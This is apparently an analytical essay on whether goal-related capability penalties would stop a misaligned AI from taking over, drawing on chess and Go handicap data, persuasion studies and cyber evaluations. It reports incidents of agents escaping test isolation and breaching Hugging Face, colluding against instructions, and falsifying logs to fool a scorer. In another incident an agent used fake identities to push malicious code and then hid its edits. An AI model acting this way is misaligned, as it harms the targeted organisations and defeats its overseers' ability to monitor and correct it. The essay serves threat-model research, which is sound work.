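The main weakness of this design is that the researchers change the goal after the shortcuts have formed. A real misaligned AI might acquire its goal gradually during training, in which case some of its shortcuts would suit that goal. To imitate this, the researchers could train the agent in settings where wealth and lighthouses always increase together, then test it in settings where they don't. An agent whose goal had become lighthouses during training might show almost no penalty, even though its developers intended it only to make the country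 rich.

The results that exist so far bear on parts of this question:

| Study | Change of goal | Cost found | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touati and colleagues | A new reward for agents that had trained without any reward | 19% below specialists with the best method | The cost of switching from an earlier goal, and how far planning or practice would reduce it |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | A hidden behaviour, such as self-promotion | 4.6% of instruction-following performance, in three models | The cost of a hidden long-term goal, and the share of the loss due to training itself |
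| Domingues and colleagues | Narrow training on bad answers that can spread to other subjects | From a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 1.3, with less coherence in most models | Whether the models had new goals, and how well they could pursue them |
| *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* | Stopping training before misalignment appears | Less than 10% of task performance, in most cases | The performance of a misaligned model at anything except its training task |
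| Huang and colleagues | Refusing harmful requests, after training to reason | 11% or 49% of the average reasoning score, depending on the examples | How much comes from the new goal and how much from the way of teaching it |

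## How much handicap superhuman game programs can absorb

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the closest thing to a measurement comes from board games. Chess and Go programs have been stronger than any person for years, and people have played many games against programs that start with a known handicap. The results show roughly how large a handicap a superhuman program can have before the best humans play as well as it does.

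Removing a piece is an imperfect analogy for a capability penalty. A chess program that starts without a rook has fewer resources but is as skilful as before, whereas a penalised AI would be less skilful with whatever resources it had. Cutting a program's computing power is a closer analogy because it makes the program choose worse moves.

### Ratings of programs and people

Magnus Carlsen led the human rating list in December 2026 with 2804, his lowest rating since 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Gukesh Dommaraju, the world champion when the November list came out, ranked 26th with a rating of 2710, according to Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион* (2026).

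Stockfish 19, the latest version of the best-known chess program, has a rating of 3905 in tests by Pohl (2026). That is 1,101 points above Carlsen's rating, and by the Elo formula Carlsen would score about one point in every 570 games against it.

That subtraction isn't really legitimate. Pohl warns that there are no human or "realistic" Elo numbers for chess programs now that they are superhuman, and he calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo. The programs get their ratings by playing one another, which can establish the differences between them but not where the scale starts. Pohl set that himself by fixing Stockfish 19 at 3905.

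The ratings of the previous version, Stockfish 18, show how much this choice matters. Pohl rates it 3875. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives it 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess that shuffle the starting positions of some pieces. Its lead over Carlsen is therefore between 1,025 and 1,289 points, depending on the list. Stockfish 17.1 led the blitz list for ordinary chess computed in May by CCRL (2026), a group of volunteer testers, with a rating of 3792.

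Rating differences within one list are more trustworthy. On the two lists for shuffled chess, the top program leads the tenth by 58 and 63 points, enough to score about 58% or 59% in games between them. If the top program lost 100 points, it would fall to 16th place on one list and 20th on the other. Its rating would still be 900 to 1,200 points above Carlsen's, but that gap isn't a reliable measure of how much stronger it would be.

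Draws may make the programs look closer in skill than they are. In Pohl's tests, 63% of games ended in a draw, even though he used openings chosen to make draws less common. The same difference in skill might produce a larger gap in results in a contest without draws.

A lead of this size doesn't guarantee winning a short match either. Carlsen was 81 points ahead of Sergey Karjakin before their 2016 title match and needed a tie-break to beat him. So a program with a 100-point penalty would lose its place at the top and become the underdog against its former equals, but it would still have a chance in some matches.

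### Playing without a piece

Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, avoid the problem of separate rating scales because the programs play against rated humans. The most useful results come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network program. Its volunteers run special versions on the website Lichess that start without a knight, a rook or a queen. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman hosts them on his home computers.

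When the volunteers launched the rook-odds version in February 2024, they expected it to play rapid games at a level of about 2300 to 2500, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* (2024). At that level, it would match a strong master but usually lose to grandmasters.

The versions then improved greatly, partly because the volunteers trained a network for odds games. An ordinary network learns mostly from positions in which both sides have a chance. A program that starts without a knight would lose to a perfect opponent whatever it played, so an ordinary network has little basis for choosing among its moves. But some of those moves are much better than others against a human, because they lead to positions in which people make mistakes.

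Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes the new network's first serious test, an 18-game match at knight odds against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. In a later exhibition, grandmaster Liang won 1 game, drew 7 and lost 6. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that all 6 losses came in the 10 fastest games. In the other 4, he won 1 and drew 3. Kaufman later raised the number of positions the program could examine before each move, and reported in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that it then scored 8.5 out of 9 in blitz against Caruana, one of the best players in the world.

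A rook is a larger handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers 31 rook-odds games in which the humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money as an incentive. The lowest-rated player was at 1900 and the highest, an international master (the title below grandmaster), at 2463. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to a dozen games running at once on one home graphics card, and still won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. A player rated 2321 would be expected to score about the same. Many of the humans were juniors whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

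An even larger handicap is to play without a queen against an opponent who is missing only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games at these odds. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, finished ahead.

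| Leela's handicap | Human's thinking time | Human player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 83% of 18 games |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Liang | 80% of 10 games |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Caruana | 94% of 9 games |
| Rook | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 75% of 59 games |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 71% of 31 games |
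| Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Xiong | 41% of 34 games |

The two rook-odds rows show that the margin depends strongly on time. Without a rook, Leela performed at 2909 in blitz, higher than any human's current rating in slow chess, but at 2321 in slow chess. That is a difference of 588 points. Kaufman puts the usual difference between human blitz and slow play at about 500, so odds games seem to widen it a little.

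For slow games, he estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. If he is right, Carlsen would score about 76% in slow games with an extra knight. With only 45 minutes each, the break-even rating at knight odds would rise to about 2700, which is almost exactly Gukesh's rating. These estimates are shaky, especially those for knight odds, because Leela played only two games at those odds in Jerusalem. But the results suggest that the program's margin over the best humans is somewhat less than a knight in slow chess and more than a rook in blitz.

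People have to play extremely well to win at rook odds. Nobody in Jerusalem won with less than 97% accuracy on Lichess's measure of how closely a player's moves match a top program's, and some players lost with more than 90%. Leela kept the position complicated, recovered ground a little at a time and waited for one serious mistake. An AI that started a conflict with too few resources might be able to do the same if the people opposing it had to act quickly for a long time.

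If Leela gave the same knight handicap to Stockfish, another leading program, Stockfish would win practically every game, since it wouldn't make the mistakes that let Leela recover against people. This is probably the clearest real example of a handicap that a machine can overcome against people but not against an equally strong machine.

The gain from special training also matters for the entanglement argument. A network that had learned its shortcuts from ordinary chess did worse in an unfamiliar kind of game, but recovered much of the loss with further training. A misaligned AI might do the same, but it would have to arrange the training itself without anyone noticing.

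### Playing with less computing power

In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated that the then-current version of the chess program Stockfish would have reached the same level on a 1994 version of the 486, a processor for ordinary personal computers. He also estimated that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed by a factor of about a hundred, equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress.

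That 486 ran at 100 megahertz, perhaps a fiftieth of the clock speed of a current desktop processor. It also did much less in each cycle and had only one core. Bringing Stockfish down to a champion's level therefore required cutting its computing power by well over 99%.

Halving a leading chess program's computing power lowers its rating by perhaps only 50 to 100 points, though each further halving lowers it by more. A penalty that halved an AI's efficiency might push the top chess program out of the top ten, but that program would still beat Magnus Carlsen almost as easily as before.

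The result may not carry over to systems built entirely on neural networks, because Hippke found that neural-network chess programs did worse on slow hardware than traditional ones. Stockfish has used a small neural network since late 2020, so the current version might not play as well on a 486.

Pohl's recent tests show that a modern chess program needs very little hardware to be superhuman. He runs Stockfish 19 on a single thread of a laptop processor, where it examines about 500,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue. On that laptop, Stockfish 19 is 94 rating points stronger than the June 2023 version, and all of that improvement comes from software.

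### Lee Sedol's two stones

In Go, the weaker player can receive a handicap by placing extra stones on the board before the game begins. Among amateurs, one stone makes up for a difference of about one rank.

Lee Sedol, who had won a single game against DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, ended his career in December 2019 with three games against HanDol, a program by the Korean company NHN. HanDol had already beaten five leading Korean professionals that year. Lee won the first game with a two-stone head start, lost the second without one, and lost the third with two stones again, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol drops to AI player in final career match* (2020).

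The first game looks like evidence that a superhuman program can lose its advantage suddenly. It lasted only 92 moves, and CGTN's *Go master Lee Se-dol beats AI player HanDol* (2019) attributes Lee's win to an early mistake by the program. Commentators quoted by The Korea Times (2019) also described unusual mistakes by HanDol and praised Lee's defensive play and his 78th move.

The press accounts don't establish why HanDol made the mistake. It may have been poorly prepared to play from behind because it had trained on even games, and Leela's improvement after special training makes this plausible. Even if so, HanDol still beat Lee, a former world-class champion, at the same handicap three days later. One win each at two stones is consistent with HanDol being about two stones stronger than Lee, but also with a much larger or smaller margin.

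### KataGo's blind spot

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found a much more serious failure in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it. It won by leading KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged badly.

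Human experts could learn the attack and use it to beat the program without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training.

These results don't fit on an Elo scale, because Elo gives each player a single rating and the results form a circle. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo.

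Repairs have had limited success. Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three remedies in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024): training on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of these stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one.

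A program can be weaker than its rating suggests in a way that an average penalty would never produce. Suppose a program scores 99% against professionals but always loses from one type of position. If ordinary play leads to that position once in a thousand games, the program's score falls to 98.9%, a loss of about 17 rating points, which is too small to cause concern. But an opponent who knew about the weakness and could reach that position in nine games out of ten would reduce the program's score to about 10%.

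A second program might have no such weakness but lose 200 rating points against every opponent. It would still score about 97% against professionals, and knowing about the penalty wouldn't help them. An informed opponent would much rather face the first program, even though the second lost far more rating points.

An unusual goal could cause either kind of loss. If ill-fitting shortcuts make an AI slightly worse at everything, every defender benefits a little without knowing anything about the AI. If they make it fail badly in a few unfamiliar situations, the average loss may be tiny, and defenders can exploit this only if they find one of those situations and can bring it about. The AI might also encounter one by itself while trying to take control, which could save people or do a lot of damage.

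An attacking AI could also search for blind spots in the tools that defenders rely on.

### Why a takeover isn't a board game

In the odds games, a program plays one person who has no outside help, and Kaufman would refuse the prize to anyone he suspected of using a chess program. A beginner with an extra rook and a free copy of Stockfish would beat Leela almost every time. The results therefore measure a margin over the best individuals, and they are weak evidence about teams that have good software of their own.

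Chess and Go also have fixed rules, so programs can practise millions of times on exactly the contest they will face. An AI can't rehearse seizing a country in the same way, and both sides could change the contest as it went on, so the AI's margin over people would probably be smaller than a chess program's.

Alternating turns favour the human player. Leela has to wait for its opponent to move, however fast it calculates, while an AI that had broken into a computer network could take thousands of actions before anyone organised a response. Even blitz may overstate how well humans would do in that phase of a conflict. Months of preparation beforehand would be more like slow chess, where people do much better.

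Both chess players can also see the whole board. A player who is a rook up knows it, and knows that the game has started. People facing a misaligned AI might not know that they have an advantage or that a conflict has begun, and a penalty that would make the AI lose an open fight may not matter much if it can prepare in secret. Concealment can also help people, since an AI may not know which of its actions they are watching.

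Finally, people can study a game program for as long as they like and lose to it without consequence. By December 2025 the Leela odds versions had played just over a million games. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day but came back to take the prize, and he said his many earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* reports its author's win with an opening line some 250 years old. Wang and colleagues could train their attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo that could not adapt.

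Developers can do some of this with an AI they suspect by running copies of it in sealed tests. But KataGo tries to win every game it plays, whereas an AI waiting for a good opportunity might never show its weaknesses in a test.

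## How far AI is ahead of people and organisations outside games

Board games put people and programs on something close to a common scale. Nobody has such a scale for persuasion, hacking or research, the skills that most takeover scenarios rely on. But researchers have compared AI with people at some of these tasks, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into a real company. Where both sides get a score, the loss that would bring the AI down to the human level is

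1 − (human score / AI score)

An AI that scores twice as much as a person can lose half its score before it falls to the person's level. The formula measures lost results, and the loss of ability that causes them may be much larger or much smaller.

### Persuasion

The clearest figures are for persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran almost 19,000 text conversations in which an AI or a person tried to persuade someone. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

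The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised for two four-hour sessions against the AI that had beaten them, then tried again.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points | Loss that would erase the lead |
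|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 64% |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 46% |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 44% |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 36% |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 30% |

A 30% loss is between the 19% shortfall that Touati and colleagues measured in agents with a new reward and the 49% of its reasoning score that one model lost to crude safety training. So a large penalty could plausibly bring an AI down to the level of the best human persuaders.

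However, the AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached group. Its messages were then about 80% shorter, and its results were 30% lower.

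The logarithm of the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect very well. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points for each halving of the number of claims. On those figures, an AI whose penalty halved the number of claims it could make would still lead the coached debaters by about 1.5 points. It could also think for longer, since few people would mind waiting a few seconds for a reply. A penalty that made its claims less relevant to the reader might reduce its effect more.

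The AI had a larger lead at raising money. It competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with the control group, the AI added 21.3 pence to the average donation and the canvassers added 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, so it would have to fall by about 69% to match the canvassers' effect.

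The 69% is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. At the top of that range, a loss of about 46% would bring the AI down to the canvassers' level. The ratio also counts only the donations that persuasion added. People in the control group presumably gave something too, so the total the AI raised was probably less than three times the canvassers' total.

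These were also low-stakes decisions, made by people chatting with strangers. An AI trying to take control might need a data-centre manager or an army officer to risk their job. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, therefore remains largely untested.

The effects on opinion also mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This would hinder an AI running a long political campaign, but not one that only needed someone to reveal a password. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, which is probably a greater concern for defenders.

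### Attacks on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model.

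AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could account for the rise from three to six. But the newer version also finished a second network that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results don't show how far AI is ahead of people. The 20 hours is an estimate of how long the work would take, and AISI gives no success rate for human experts on the same network. Among AISI's shorter tasks, Mythos Preview completed the six longest on every attempt. Each would take an expert at least eight hours. Because the model always passed, these tasks can't show how much ability it could lose and still pass.

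The networks also had no active defenders, and a model lost nothing by setting off an alert. AISI described its test networks in the same way in July. The lack of defenders matters for a penalised AI because, if one failure ended an attempt, a penalty of about two percentage points at each step would cut a 60% completion rate to 30%.

If nobody is watching, the AI can try again. With ten independent attempts, the penalised AI would still have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the first failure alerted defenders who shut it out, it would have only one attempt, and the penalty would halve its chance of success.

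Defenders can use the same models. The UK Government held weekly hackathons in which teams used advanced AI to look for flaws in public government code. In a two-week exercise on a test version of its own research platform, AISI found several faults, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. Attackers can't use flaws that defenders have already repaired, so tests on a network that never changes probably overstate an AI's margin over a well-run organisation.

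### Open-ended research

Some routes to catastrophe require an AI to discover something, such as a new weapon or a way to build better AI. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this ability with the research questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

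The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also asked other AI systems for reviews, which raised many of the same problems the authors later did, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their budget for the model unspent.

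Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw almost all the same failures. So the AI had no lead in this kind of research that a capability penalty could remove.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage, however, because they had six days, while the authors had worked on their papers for months. The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two machine-learning papers are weak evidence about other fields, especially those such as mathematics where a program can sometimes check the answer.

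Agents do much better when they can measure their progress. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as improving the training of small language models, where a program scores every attempt. Hacking often gives similar feedback, because an agent can see whether a command worked. An AI planning to govern a country would get much less feedback, and might not learn that its plan was bad until people resisted.

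### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having high-level access to several groups of machines.

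OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though they were supposed to work separately. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible exercises, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

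Passing a test is about as close as a goal can get to what training rewards. If the entanglement argument is right, these agents' harmful goal carried little or no penalty. The breach therefore shows what an unpenalised system could do, but doesn't show how much worse a system with a stranger goal would have performed.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through the AI-assisted monitoring described earlier. Its staff removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to help because the material looked like an attack, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

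OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. On 19 July, an alert drew its staff to suspicious activity inside its own systems. The next day they found evidence linking its agents to the breach, which Hugging Face had already made public, and stopped the tests. There had been earlier signs of trouble:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission.
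- On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down and made repairs, but cyber tests resumed two days later.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

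Nobody can calculate the penalty that would have stopped the agents, because one episode is not enough to establish a success rate and no human hackers attempted the same break-in for comparison. The dates give a rough idea of how much slower the agents could have been. They reached the internet on 8 July and first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. If that had taken three times as long, they would still have been inside two days before OpenAI's alert.

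But many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. If those agents had been three times slower, they would have stopped before the break-in began. The attack also happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. A slowdown that would have made little difference in July could make an attack fail against a company that responds that quickly.

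### The maintainer who refused

Later that month, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project during an AISI hacking exercise that gave several models access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, researched the project's maintainers, the people who approve changes. It used fake identities to press one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless.

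AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

The maintainer's refusal shows the limits of the persuasion results. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had little reason to be suspicious and couldn't easily check what they read. The maintainer could read the code, and reviewing strangers' contributions was part of the job. An AI may be much better than a champion debater at changing a stranger's opinion but have little or no advantage over someone who checks its work.

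But one refusal doesn't show how often other maintainers would refuse. AISI thinks that the agents came close to succeeding in several cases, and that vigilant people stopped them where no reliable technical barrier existed.

### The margins together

Only the persuasion experiments allow a figure for the penalty that would erase an AI's lead:

| Contest | Human comparator | Result | Penalty that would erase the lead |
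|---|---|---|---|
| Changing opinions by text | Elite debaters after coaching | AI ahead by 4.1 points | About 30% of the AI's effect |
| The same, at human length and speed | The same debaters | A tie | None needed |
| Raising donations by text | Professional canvassers | 21.3 pence against 6.6 | About 69% of the AI's effect |
| Taking over a simulated network | An expert, who would need an estimated 20 hours | 6 of 10 attempts succeeded | Unknown, without a human success rate or active defenders |
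| Machine-learning research | The authors of two unpublished papers | The authors rejected both AI papers | None needed |
| Breaking into Hugging Face | Staff at Hugging Face and OpenAI | The agents got in, and staff later removed them | Unknown, from one episode |
| Planting malicious code | One maintainer | The maintainer refused | None needed in this case |

AI's two largest measured leads are over individuals who have to reply in real time without help. This fits the chess results, in which people did much worse at blitz than in slow games. AI had no measurable lead where people had months to work or could inspect what it gave them. An AI attempting a takeover might face both kinds of contest, and a capability penalty too small to matter in real-time exchanges could determine the outcome when people have more time or can check what the AI gives them.

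### Why a breach is not control

The agents that entered Hugging Face gained access to computers that the company could rebuild and credentials that it could replace. To control a society, an AI would have to prevent such repairs and also influence people who don't take orders from a computer network, such as soldiers and police.

These agents weren't attempting anything like that. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch them off. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model, but four days later its staff found and shut down another version from the same family.

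A breach could still be the first step towards control if it happened inside an AI company. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An AI that secretly kept such access might be able to weaken the monitoring and influence how the company trained the AI's successors. At that stage it would only have to avoid discovery by one company's staff, not defeat a whole society.

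The incidents of July 2026 are a poor guide to whether people could contain such an AI, because the Hugging Face attackers put much more effort into deceiving an automatic scorer than into deceiving people. They looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. An AI that used the same skills against human investigators would be harder to catch.

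Defenders may improve too. In both incidents, the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and OpenAI claims that the monitoring in its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. AISI is adding tighter internet controls and monitoring that can block an agent while it acts. Neither organisation has shown that such measures would stop a more capable system that was trying to defeat them. The known cases were all noticed by somebody, so we can't tell from them how often an AI has succeeded undetected.

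## What a gap between two AI systems amounts to in time and in odds

Even a small penalty leaves an AI behind a rival of the same generation. In December 2015, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed how much that would matter, in the comments on Arbital's article about the orthogonality thesis.

### Whether 95% is enough

Yudkowsky considered 95% efficiency enough for the thesis to be true, as long as the paperclip maximiser had practically the same technology as its peers. Christiano (2015) had assumed that 95% was too low. He was thinking of asymptotic equivalence, which means that the paperclip maximiser's efficiency approaches 100% as systems become more sophisticated. By that standard, an agent stuck at 95% forever would count against the thesis.

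The stricter standard is mainly useful to people who design AI. Christiano thought they should aim for no loss unless that proved impossible, because he found many estimates of efficiency sloppy. Yudkowsky's 95% standard is closer to the practical question of whether a loss would change who wins.

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI with human values could lose 5% of its thinking efficiency without being at a disadvantage in colonising other galaxies, or in taking over the world while AI was rapidly improving itself. He thought the disadvantage would be small even if AI improved slowly. Christiano called such a loss "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic".

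In this example the AI with human values has the penalty, so the conclusion is about how much people would lose if good goals made an AI slightly less capable. If a misaligned AI lost 5% instead and its rival lost nothing, people would gain about as little as they lose in the example, and only if the rival protected them.

### A race with luck in it

Christiano based his verdict on a toy model in which two projects race and the more productive one takes over the world. In the model, productivity depends heavily on luck and follows a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. About two-thirds of projects have between half and twice the median productivity.

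Suppose the penalised project keeps a fraction e of its efficiency. On the logarithmic scale, its average falls behind its rival's by ln(1/e). Both projects have their own luck, with a standard deviation of ln 2 each, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × ln 2. The chance that the penalised project finishes ahead is therefore

Φ(ln e / (√2 ln 2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Christiano gave the answer for a 5% loss, about 48%. The formula also gives 24% for a loss of half and 1% for a loss of nine-tenths.

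He picked the amount of luck for illustration, and the results depend heavily on it:

| Efficiency lost | Chance of leading if luck typically changes productivity by 10% | By a factor of 2 | By a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 48% | 49% |
| 19% | 6% | 41% | 47% |
| 50% | Almost none | 24% | 42% |
| 90% | Almost none | 1% | 24% |

A 19% penalty would almost decide a race between two companies with nearly identical methods, staff and hardware. But even a 50% penalty would matter little if one lucky discovery could make a project ten times as productive.

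The penalty matters more when there are more rivals, because the penalised project has to beat the luckiest of them. With ten equal projects, each has a 10% chance of winning. If luck is again a factor of two, losing 5% of its efficiency lowers a project's chance to 8.9%, a relative drop of 11%, compared with 4% when there is only one rival. Losing half lowers it to about 1.5%.

A longer race also favours the more efficient project if luck averages out. Suppose the projects' luck changes independently from one period to the next and the project with the better average wins. A 5% loss then leaves the penalised project with a 40% chance of winning after 25 periods and 30% after 100. But a longer race may not average out lasting luck, such as happening to hire the best researchers, which could give a project an advantage for years.

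After considering his other views, Christiano estimated the harm from a 5% loss at perhaps tenths of a percent. That is lower than the two-point drop in the toy model, because the drop matters only if the future depends on such a race. If the chance of that were one in ten, the expected drop would be 0.2 points. He also hoped that even slight coordination between projects would prevent most of the harm.

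### From odds to months

The delay from a level penalty can also be given in months. If capability doubles every T months, a system that keeps a fraction e of its capability is behind an otherwise equal system by

T × log₂(1/e) months

If capability doubled every four months, a 5% loss would put an AI nine days behind. A 19% loss, the shortfall of the best method for preparing agents for new rewards, would put it about five weeks behind. Losing half would put it four months behind, losing 90% about 13 months, and losing even 99.9% only about 40 months.

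That delay stays the same while the doubling time does, whereas the delay from a growth penalty starts smaller and accumulates. In five years, an AI whose capability doubles every four months doubles it 15 times. With a 5% growth penalty it manages only 14.25 doublings, which leaves its rival ahead by a factor of

2^0.75 ≈ 1.7

The penalised AI is then three months behind, but with a 5% level penalty it would still be only nine days behind. In the toy model, a 1.7-fold gap gives it about a 30% chance of leading.

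When AI helps to build better AI, a penalty to capability can also slow later improvement. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in a November 2026 report that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty.

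With those central figures, an unusual goal that halved the AI's contribution would reduce the pace from 2 times the old rate to 1.6 times, a growth penalty of 20%. If the goal reduced the contribution by 5%, the penalty would be 2%. However, an AI that improves its developer's models is doing work that training rewarded, so the penalty might not apply. The estimates are also hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

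### Why these months are only approximate

The four-month figure comes from METR's time horizons. A model's horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, while a January note by METR (2026) gives six to seven months for the longer trend. With the longer doubling time, halving a model's horizon would put it six or seven months behind.

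The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that one plausible kind of error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At four months per doubling, that shift equals almost five months of progress. A March analysis by METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting the data could lower recent horizons by up to 35%, which equals two and a half months. Some of these errors would affect two models in the same direction, which makes comparisons between models somewhat safer, but a penalty of 10% or 20% would still be very hard to detect.

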